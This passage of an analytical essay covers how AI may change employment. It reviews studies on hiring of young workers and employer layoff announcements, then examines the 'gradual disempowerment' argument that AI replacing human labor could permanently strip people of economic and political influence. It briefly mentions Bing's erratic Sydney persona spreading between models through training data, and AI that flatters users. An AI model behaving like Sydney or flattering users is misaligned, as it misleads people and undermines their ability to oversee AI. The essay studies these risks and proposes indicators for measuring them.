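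This is roughly what you would expect if writing code was never most of the job. In earlier studies, coding took anywhere from 9% to 61% of developers' time. If AI made coding instantaneous and the rest of the work took as long as before, a developer at the low end would get about 10% more done, and one at the high end about two and a half times as much.

### Could the gap close suddenly?

Many of these barriers exist because AI does only parts of jobs, so one improvement in capability could remove several of them at once. An agent that could run a whole project would not need people to pass the work from one step to the next. It could read the company's files and messages to learn much of what a new employee learns, and it could fill a vacancy without the firm redesigning everyone else's job.

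Learning on the job may be the hardest part of replacing a worker. AI companies currently train models on specific skills, such as building financial models in Excel. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, AI with fully human abilities is not imminent.

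Gradual progress on single tasks can suddenly change how many whole projects get finished. In the ten-step example, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% increases the share of finished projects from 35% to 60%, and raising it to 99% increases the share to 90%. Mertens and colleagues found that models' success rate on text tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025. If the trend continues, they expect 88–97% on most text tasks by 2030. For a job of ten such tasks in a row, with nobody checking the work, the chance of completing all ten would have risen from under 1% to about 3%, and would reach 28–74% by 2030.

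Firms could also cut back on checking abruptly. Suppose 95% of a model's deliverables are acceptable. Using GDPval's figures, reviewing every deliverable and redoing the failures takes an average of 129 minutes of human time per task, about a third of what the work takes without AI. If the firm reviews only one in ten, human time falls to about 13 minutes, but between 4% and 5% of deliverables go out with undetected faults. That rate might be tolerable for product descriptions but not for prescriptions.

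Firms have a financial reason to wait and then automate all at once. Imas and a co-author imagine a firm that employs 200 people, for a total of $12 million a year, in a job made up of 20 equally long tasks. Automating one task costs $10 million and saves at most $600,000 a year, so the investment takes almost 17 years to pay off. But if other companies' products have already automated the other 19, automating the last one saves the full $12 million a year and pays off within a year. A reader of their essay concludes that such workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, so adoption can come in jumps even when AI improves smoothly.

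Narayanan and Kapoor do not think better models will remove the barriers. They argue that people will move on to harder decisions as AI takes over some of the current ones, and that society can choose to keep humans accountable through law and professional norms. In a 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start does not show that AI will keep following the pattern of earlier technologies.

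Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends partly on what AI can do. They say software teams should keep testing and understanding their code partly because today's AI is so unreliable. Better agents would weaken that reason, but they would not change who is legally liable or who needs a license. Even the best of today's agents fails nearly four in five of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A sudden change is most plausible in jobs that have few distinct tasks, require no license and involve mistakes that are easy to fix. Much of customer service fits that description better than medicine or law.

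### What a test would have to measure

Gans lists six things to find out before basing a forecast on exposure to AI: which tasks AI can do, what expertise the remaining tasks require, whether workers use the freed time to do better work, how firms will redesign the job, how elastic demand is, and what the available data leave out. Benchmarks such as GDPval mainly address the first.

A better test would measure how much paid human time each acceptable result takes, with and without AI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an Asterisk debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan describes the basic method of giving a tool to some people but not others and comparing the two groups. The phone company could give an AI agent to a randomly chosen half of its teams for three months. Its representatives answer 50 calls in an eight-hour day, or one every 9.6 minutes. If the teams with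 the agent needed only 4.8 minutes of human time per resolved call, including corrections, repeat calls and complaints, A would be 9.6/4.8, or 2.

The trial would have to cover the whole job, including angry customers and network failures. It should also record whether the agent recognizes the calls it cannot handle, because that determines how much less checking the company can do. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to develop their agent leaderboard into a warning system for abilities that could transform an industry, but they think reaching such a capability threshold is necessary for a real effect, not always sufficient.

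Even a well-run trial would measure only A. If A = 2, the company could go from 100 representatives to 71 or to 141, depending on an elasticity that has to be estimated from data on how customers respond to cheaper or faster service. Forecasting when the jobs would change would also require records of how many hours firms use AI and for which tasks.

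## What has AI done to jobs so far?

In the United States, AI has not detectably reduced total employment, but it has probably slowed the hiring of young people in some highly exposed occupations. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second.

The latest US figures are ambiguous, and a single month's change could have many causes. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when they had been expected to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%.

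The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks for AI's effects over longer periods. Its October 14 update found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also studies the occupational mix, or how employment is divided among occupations. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which describes an earlier version covering the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, employment would fall in the jobs most at risk. The lab instead found broad stability, and in October 2026 changes in the mix still did not clearly track AI's arrival.

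This method can miss changes within an occupation. If law firms stopped hiring junior paralegals but kept all their experienced ones, paralegals' share of total employment would hardly change at first.

### Hiring falls before headcount does

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied the effects of adopting GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, among 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38% of American programmers. Early adopters were larger and were already hiring more before Copilot came out, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon therefore used the timing of firms' regular software-buying reviews. Firms with a review soon after the launch had an early opportunity to buy Copilot, and that timing presumably had nothing to do with how many programmers they wanted.

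Among firms that adopted Copilot because of such a review, quarterly technical hiring was 29% lower after a year. Copilot had no detectable effect on departures or total technical staff. These results can all be true because quarterly hiring is small relative to headcount. If a firm with 1,000 programmers normally hires 30 each quarter, a 29% cut means about nine fewer hires. That is less than 1% of its programmers, which is hard to detect amid normal changes in headcount.

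The firms also shifted toward experienced workers and toward jobs that combine some coding with broader design work. This is the strongest American evidence that AI itself changes hiring, but it covers only one tool and one kind of work. The programmers these firms did not hire may also have found jobs elsewhere. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, similarly found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are not leaving or losing their jobs any faster than before, but they take longer to find new ones. Kaymak compares occupations rather than firms that did and did not adopt AI, so the cause could be something else that affects exposed occupations.

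### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of AI and employment, uses records from the payroll company ADP. It tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to language models.

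Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a shortfall of 19%, which compares the exposed occupations with the others. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had about 89 at the end and the others had about 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

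Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job displacement.

The shortfall has grown since the first version of the study in August 2025, though less than the headlines suggest. That version estimated it at 13% and a later one at 16%, both using a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The current 19% comes from the simpler comparison above, which would have given 15% for the July 2025 data. Measured the same way at both dates, the shortfall grew by four percentage points in eleven months, rather than the six between the first and current published figures.

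Reduced hiring explains most of the gap. Young workers have left their jobs at a lower rate since 2022, and that rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay has hardly diverged between the two groups, either for new hires or for people who stayed at the same firm. However, ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses, commissions and stock, which matter most in highly exposed, well-paid occupations. Employers may also be slow to change salaries even when they want fewer workers.

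Compared with American employers as a whole, ADP's sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations, and young people whom these firms turned away may have gone to smaller ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed group grew 13 percentage points less than in the least exposed group in the ADP data, but only about 2 points less in the survey, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are close for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one source and 21 in the other. They differ mostly for education, health care and public administration. The decline in white-collar industries is fairly well established, but the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country.

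### Did AI cause the decline?

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think AI is the wrong explanation. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they also found that job postings declined more in occupations more exposed to AI, but the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. The timing fits that year's rise in interest rates better than the arrival of language models.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in occupations exposed to AI. In the August 2026 version of their payroll study, occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction work, tend to have low exposure to AI, and controlling for this sensitivity leaves the estimated gap at 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after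 rates had peaked and begun to fall. This evidence is limited because the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

The pandemic further complicates the timing. From 2018–2019 to mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points in relative terms. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the pandemic boom, which had been fully reversed by about November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The other 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal.

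Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation because exposed occupations employ many more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of workers with degrees, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9. In a second sample, it shrinks from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

Which figure is better depends on what the control for education removes. If the pandemic disrupted young people's education and made recent graduates less attractive to employers, the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge that schools and universities teach, so controlling for education could also remove part of AI's effect. Problems with recent graduates should have little effect on occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Even there, employment of young people grew in the least exposed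 jobs and fell in the most exposed. Exposure made less difference in occupations in which more than 70% of workers have degrees.

Remote work is another possible explanation for the apparent link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link in data from online professional profiles and job postings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP payroll data and found that exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

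The European Central Bank, quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), says existing evidence "does not yet allow this pattern to be attributed" specifically to generative AI or to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

### Denmark and Norway

The most direct way to test the AI explanation is to see whether the decline is larger at firms that use AI. The ADP study could not do this because its firm records were anonymous, but *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does it for Denmark. The paper uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, accounting and teaching. It links the answers to government records of everyone's earnings and hours, then compares people and workplaces that had adopted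 chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after ChatGPT's launch.

They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 2% two years after the launch. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day and of people who said they had become much more productive. Denmark had the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, and those workplaces did not change whom they hired.

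Many workers' tasks did change. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces with active chatbot programs, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupations, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but too few switched to affect average earnings.

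This is good evidence against a large early effect of chatbots, but it has two important limits. The records end in December 2024, so they don't cover the AI agents that came later. And about 40% of workers in the comparison group, whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, had still tried them at work. If AI reduced hiring at both kinds of workplace, comparing them would understate its effect. That might partly explain why Raymond and Dillon found a large fall in hiring among firms that adopted Copilot while Humlum and Vestergaard found none, although the two studies also differ in country, tool and type of worker.

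*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses later data from Norway, covering all private-sector employment up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed, a negligible difference. A second Norwegian study, which Norwegian SciTech News reported as *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026), compared workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations up to March 2025. Slow adoption is unlikely to explain these results, since 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI on the job in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Because Norwegian employers had access to the same models, these studies make it harder to argue that AI's capabilities directly caused the American decline.

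### Automation and augmentation in the use of Claude

If AI is replacing young workers, the decline should be concentrated in occupations where people delegate tasks to it. Researchers can check this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic compiles from the use of its Claude models. The index matches requests to O*NET tasks, and Claude labels them as automation, augmentation or neither. If a customer service representative has Claude write the whole reply to a complaint, that would probably count as automation, while asking for comments on a draft would count as augmentation.

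Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined these labels with their payroll data. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that were one standard deviation higher in automation. This association weakened steadily with age. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. When they repeated the analysis with releases of the index from September 2025 to April 2026, the difference associated with automation was about 8 points. Explanations based on interest rates or remote work do not predict this contrast between automation and augmentation, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

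Changes in the automation share between releases are hard to interpret because the coverage of the data changed. The March 2025 release included only Anthropic's consumer app, while later releases also include requests that companies' own software sends to Claude. Often no person is waiting to discuss the answers to these requests, so including them would probably raise the overall automation share even if nobody had changed how they worked.

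A high automation share also does not mean high job displacement, because the index counts requests rather than workers. An accountant who has Claude reconcile the same accounts every morning adds to the automation share and remains employed. The index would not change if the accountant's employer replaced half the department with another company's AI agent, or decided not to advertise a job.

Comparing states gives similar but weaker evidence. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most and by less in the states where they use it least. But states with heavy Claude use may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

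### What employers announce

The figures that get the most press coverage come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. A year earlier the count was 54,694.

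AI's share of announced job cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, more than fourfold, while the number of cuts attributed to AI rose 2.6-fold. The share rose faster because total cuts fell from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), so the share alone overstates the growth in cuts attributed to AI. More than half of the fall in the total came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92%.

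After three quiet months, AI accounted for 28% of the job cuts announced in November, or about 21,000 jobs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI, whereas earlier mostly technology companies had done so.

These are employers' own explanations, and employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. Telling investors that a company is reorganizing around AI sounds better than admitting that it hired too many people or is losing customers. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI data centers, without AI doing any of the work those people did. But a company that expects trouble from its union, its customers or politicians may cite efficiency instead of AI. Giella reports that no employer in New York cited AI in a WARN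 notice in the year after the state began asking about it. Even an honest employer may not know how to answer, because a single reorganization can involve new software, weak sales and a merger.

Announced job cuts may also happen years later or not at all. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which gives it years to change its plans. The count also excludes hiring, and employers' announced hiring plans were up 36% for the year. The total of 142,393 is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. The Challenger figures help show which industries have started to connect AI with job cuts, but they are a poor measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

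### Why the sources disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different groups of people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% decline in employment among those exposed young workers would therefore lower total employment in the sample by at most about 0.6% (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). Total employment in the sample grew by 6% over the same period. The Yale Budget Lab could easily find no effect in the national figures even if AI caused the entire decline among these workers.

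*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Their unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed did not change the result.

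This finding is more compatible with Kaymak and the payroll study than it seems. A gap that opened gradually from late 2022 would not show up as a spike in 2026. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a restaurant counts as employed, but does not appear among the young programmers on ADP's payrolls. The household survey is also small, so it can miss a moderate change in such a narrow group. Fairlie and Wu do largely rule out the sudden wave of graduate unemployment that some business leaders had predicted for the summer.

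Studies of layoffs and studies of hiring also measure different things, since a company that stops replacing people who leave can shrink for years without announcing job cuts. Apart from employers' announcements, the main sign of extra layoffs comes from California, where Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) use unemployment insurance claims to run the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe related work by the same team as suggestive evidence that layoff rates are higher among AI-exposed workers with college degrees.

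I am most confident that there had been no large loss of jobs across the economy by mid-2026, and that where employment in exposed occupations did fall, it fell mostly because firms hired fewer young people. AI plausibly caused a substantial part of this fall, and the Copilot study makes that more plausible, but the size of its contribution is unknown. The payroll data end three months before GPT-6 Astra came out, and the Danish data end nearly two years before, so neither can show how the newest models will affect jobs.

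Most workers who are highly exposed to AI have kept their jobs even as models' test scores have risen steeply, which weakens the case for a gate. A risk indicator looks more useful, provided it includes hiring by age and occupation, because counting only layoffs would have missed most of the change so far.

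## Could the end of human labor cost people their influence?

The job losses so far are far too small to weaken anyone's influence over an economy or a government. The argument that labor substitution could eventually do so comes mainly from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Whittlestone's essay. It describes a catastrophe that could happen without a rogue AI or an attack. In its scenario, companies, officials and consumers each have good reasons to use AI instead of people, and together their choices leave people without much say.

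Arranged around labor, the argument has five premises:

1. AI does so much of the work that the economy no longer depends on human labor.
2. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
3. Without that need, votes, property and law are too weak to keep them serving people.
4. A failure in one of them spreads to the others before they can correct it.
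5. People cannot later regain the influence they have lost.

If any of these is false, the argument fails, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### What human work would be worth

People could be worse than AI at everything and still have work. Computing power is limited, so a company that uses it for one task can't use it for another. The company therefore benefits from leaving a task to people when AI could be doing something more valuable, a principle economists call comparative advantage.

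Suppose the phone company has a computer cluster that can answer 60 calls an hour, ten times as many as a representative. The company could instead rent the cluster to a drug developer for $1,000 an hour. Matching one representative takes a tenth of the cluster, which would otherwise earn $100 an hour, so the company would pay a person up to $100 an hour to answer the phone. If better software lets the cluster answer 6,000 calls an hour, matching a representative takes only a thousandth of it, and the most the company would pay a person falls to $1 an hour.

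Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of the whole economy on this idea. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that computing power keeps growing and that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. In the long run, a worker's wage can then be no higher than

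W = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replace the worker in their most computing-intensive task, and A is the value of what a unit of computing power produces.

Output keeps growing with total computing power, but wages do not, so the labor share approaches zero. Restrepo's upper limit on that share is H / (Q + H), where Q is the world's computing power and H is the amount needed to replace all human labor. His high estimate is that a human brain performs 10^18 operations a second, which makes H about 8 × 10^27 for 8 billion people. The world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, so today the limit is close to 100% and does not constrain the labor share. If they could perform 10^28, the limit would be 44%, and at 10^30 it would be 0.8%.

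Computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has grown about a thousandfold since. At that pace, reaching 10^30 would take more than half a century. The labor share could collapse much sooner if replacing a worker takes far less computing than a brain performs, which is quite possible.

A tiny labor share would not necessarily make workers poor. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. To prove this, he imagines moving some workers to a zone without AI, where they work exactly as they used to. If they earned less outside the zone than they could produce inside it, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least that much outside.

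This result applies to workers as a group, so people with particular skills could still lose badly. It also fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI companies would pay more for. Restrepo answers that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and income from land would still rise when added together. But that total could rise while wages fall, which would hurt workers who own no land. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this kind of competition could lead to "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy. In the milder "relative disempowerment", people live well but control a shrinking share of resources.

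Some work might stay with people permanently. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as energy production, logistics and science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, live performance and customer support. He argues that AI will eventually do all bottleneck work because the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, but that computing power may always have better uses than supplementary work. AI may never automate much of human work, in his view, because the people doing it would earn too little to be worth replacing. Fortune (2026) overstated this as a claim that AI won't automate most human work.

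The first premise is therefore plausible if AGI arrives and computing becomes abundant. Today's test scores cannot establish whether those conditions will be met. The premise does not require mass unemployment. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but in his AGI economy their work would not be needed.

### Why employers and governments need people

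A strike works because it costs the employer money. If a phone company's 100 representatives walk out, all 5,000 daily calls go unanswered. Once an AI agent can resolve 3,000 of them, a strike leaves only 2,000 unanswered, and the company can hold out longer. Workers can therefore lose bargaining power before any of them lose their jobs, because the company only needs to have the agent ready to use.

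Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, treat this as a safety problem in its own right. They argue that AI increases the supply of once-scarce skills, which holds down the wages of people who have them, while investors are largely unaffected. They cite a study that found job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual work after ChatGPT's launch. This drop shows weaker demand for some kinds of work, but it is only indirect evidence about bargaining power.

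Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers get their money by working. If income stopped going to workers, businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. Firms would also let AI choose their suppliers and investments, because a company that insisted on human approval would be slower than its competitors.

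Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI security force might obey any order, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they started.

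Culture has the loosest connection with jobs. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit will weaken once AI systems write and recommend much of what people read. They give the early example of Sydney, an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could then produce the same behavior in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. The example shows that a pattern can spread among AI systems, but not that it can take over a culture.

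### The comparison with oil states

Rentier states get most of their income from a resource such as oil, so they already depend little on their citizens' work, and many neglect their people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect governments and companies that rely on income from AI to lose their incentive to invest in people in the same way. Even if parents always prefer human teachers, for example, a government that doesn't need educated workers gains little by paying for schools.

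Living conditions vary widely among oil states, though. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers provide welfare when they need to do so to stay in power. Drago and Laine reply that with AI surveillance and autonomous drones, rulers would have less to fear from a revolt.

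Statistical studies moderately support the comparison. Ross (2015) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had found no link between dependence on oil and a loss of democracy. They compared each country with itself over time because oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil.

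Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They attributed the change to governments capturing oil income that foreign companies used to take. Lall reached the same conclusion using a different method for handling missing data. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, a meta-analysis, also found a negative association between oil and democracy, though it varies considerably by region and institutions.

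The best of this evidence is about dictatorships that persist, and it gives much less reason to think that an established democracy would abandon its citizens. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* warns that Norway and the Congo, which Drago and Laine contrast, differ in too many other ways to show why their outcomes diverged.

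Norway is also a mild test, because only about 30% of its government revenue comes from oil and the state still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and staff the police. AI could eventually replace people in all of these roles, so the record of oil states may understate the danger.

### Votes, property and aligned AI

Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies look after them, partly because they vote and own property. Perhaps everyone could live that way. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, similarly argues that under most forms of disempowerment people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI, so their protection has to be political.

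Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who kept formal power would keep real power. Legislators might still vote on every law while AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, drafted the text and explained it to them. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay critical of their paper, Kulveit points to Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in it.

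Another commenter objects that English kings lost their power through force or the threat of it, not quiet drift. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way peacefully because they knew they could meet a similar fate. If that is the right precedent, people in power would notice the threat and fight, and their defeat would look more like a violent AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

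The critical essay argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax anything that AI systems earn. A government could even give every citizen an investment portfolio and let them spend only the returns. Kulveit replies that it is hard to own a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. England's landed aristocracy, for example, lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. He adds that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. The critic answers that this is already true.

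The critic accepts that ownership could become extremely concentrated. On either account, someone who lives on wages and owns nothing would lose influence. The dispute is largely about whether the richest and most powerful people would lose it too. For a risk assessment, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because nearly everyone losing their influence to a small elite would be a severe harm.

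*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that AI is unlikely to disempower everyone unless it is misaligned, meaning it does not do what the people in charge of it want. If AI were aligned, the leaders of a few governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading, and would have strong reasons to cooperate once they knew. The critic guesses that total disempowerment despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic also suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI might even be good for people, since they are often selfish and incompetent.

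Kulveit replies by asking whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is turning into a dictatorship. Trying to make the best case for the paper, the critic adds that users might prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, leading companies to stop offering truthful AI. The critic finds this scenario coherent but unlikely.

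These replies show that the protections people get from votes, property and aligned AI each depend on the government continuing to respect them, but not that those protections would fail.

### How one failure spreads

Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for their living, while it no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because repairing the economy makes people rely more on the state just as the state has less reason to care about them.

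*Position* (2026) recommends taxing AI use soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. But such a tax would make AI a source of government income. Andersen and Ross's work suggests that this is a drawback, since they argue that the oil curse began when governments gained control of oil revenue.

Companies can also use money to gain political influence. The tobacco industry spent decades shaping laws and attitudes about smoking, and AI companies have similar reasons to oppose rules that would reduce their profits. A country that protected human roles at the expense of growth might fall behind rivals that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider most limits on AI to be stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

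Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in the paper he criticizes makes matters worse. In its scenario, societies slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as if no party would ever win an election by promising to stop the slide. People have interpreted, resisted and redirected new technologies in the past, but Jedlička does not find this reassuring, because he expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI exists.

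His criticism weakens the claim that failures would spread unchecked. But people have the most leverage to resist while employers and governments still need them, which is also when the harm is hardest to see.

### Could people win their influence back?

A loss of influence is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanence as a separate condition, so people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. AI doing a task that people used to do is not enough. Not everyone considers a smaller human share of influence harmful. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose much of their relative wealth and authority but live safely alongside AI.

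A slow process would leave time to respond, so the critic of Kulveit and colleagues suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is easier to understand and more capable AI can help. But the process may not stay slow. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which firms can replace workers gradually at first and then suddenly as AI gets better at coordination. In Restrepo's model, wages fall in abrupt steps if progress depends mainly on better algorithms rather than more computing power.

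According to Princeton University, regions in one model are more likely to avoid the resource curse if they have more human and social capital. But a shock can make even a diversified region dependent on its resource, and the region may then struggle to escape that dependence even if conditions improve. It is unknown whether anything similar holds for countries that come to depend on AI.

Permanence has the least evidence of the five premises. Kulveit and colleagues describe ways people might lose the power to correct course, but they do not estimate how likely this is. They quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. His estimate, like the critic's factor of ten, is a personal judgment, not a calculation from data.

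### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the labor share, along with AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For culture, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content people still create. For government, they propose tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and how much democratic processes still affect policy.

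Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from taxes on AI companies and their suppliers approached oil's share in those two countries, they would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. The index draws on AI's share of people's attention, human oversight of what gets recommended, and the time people spend with each other compared with the time they spend with AI. It also includes the diversity of AI-made culture divided by that of a human baseline, capped at 1. On a smaller scale, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI for signs that it distorts users' beliefs or value judgments.

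Most of these measures would show a loss of influence only after it had begun. Kulveit and colleagues also list where any tipping points lie as an open research question, so there is no basis yet for a threshold that could be used to decide whether to release a model. The labor share and the sources of tax revenue are the most practical risk indicators because governments already collect the data.

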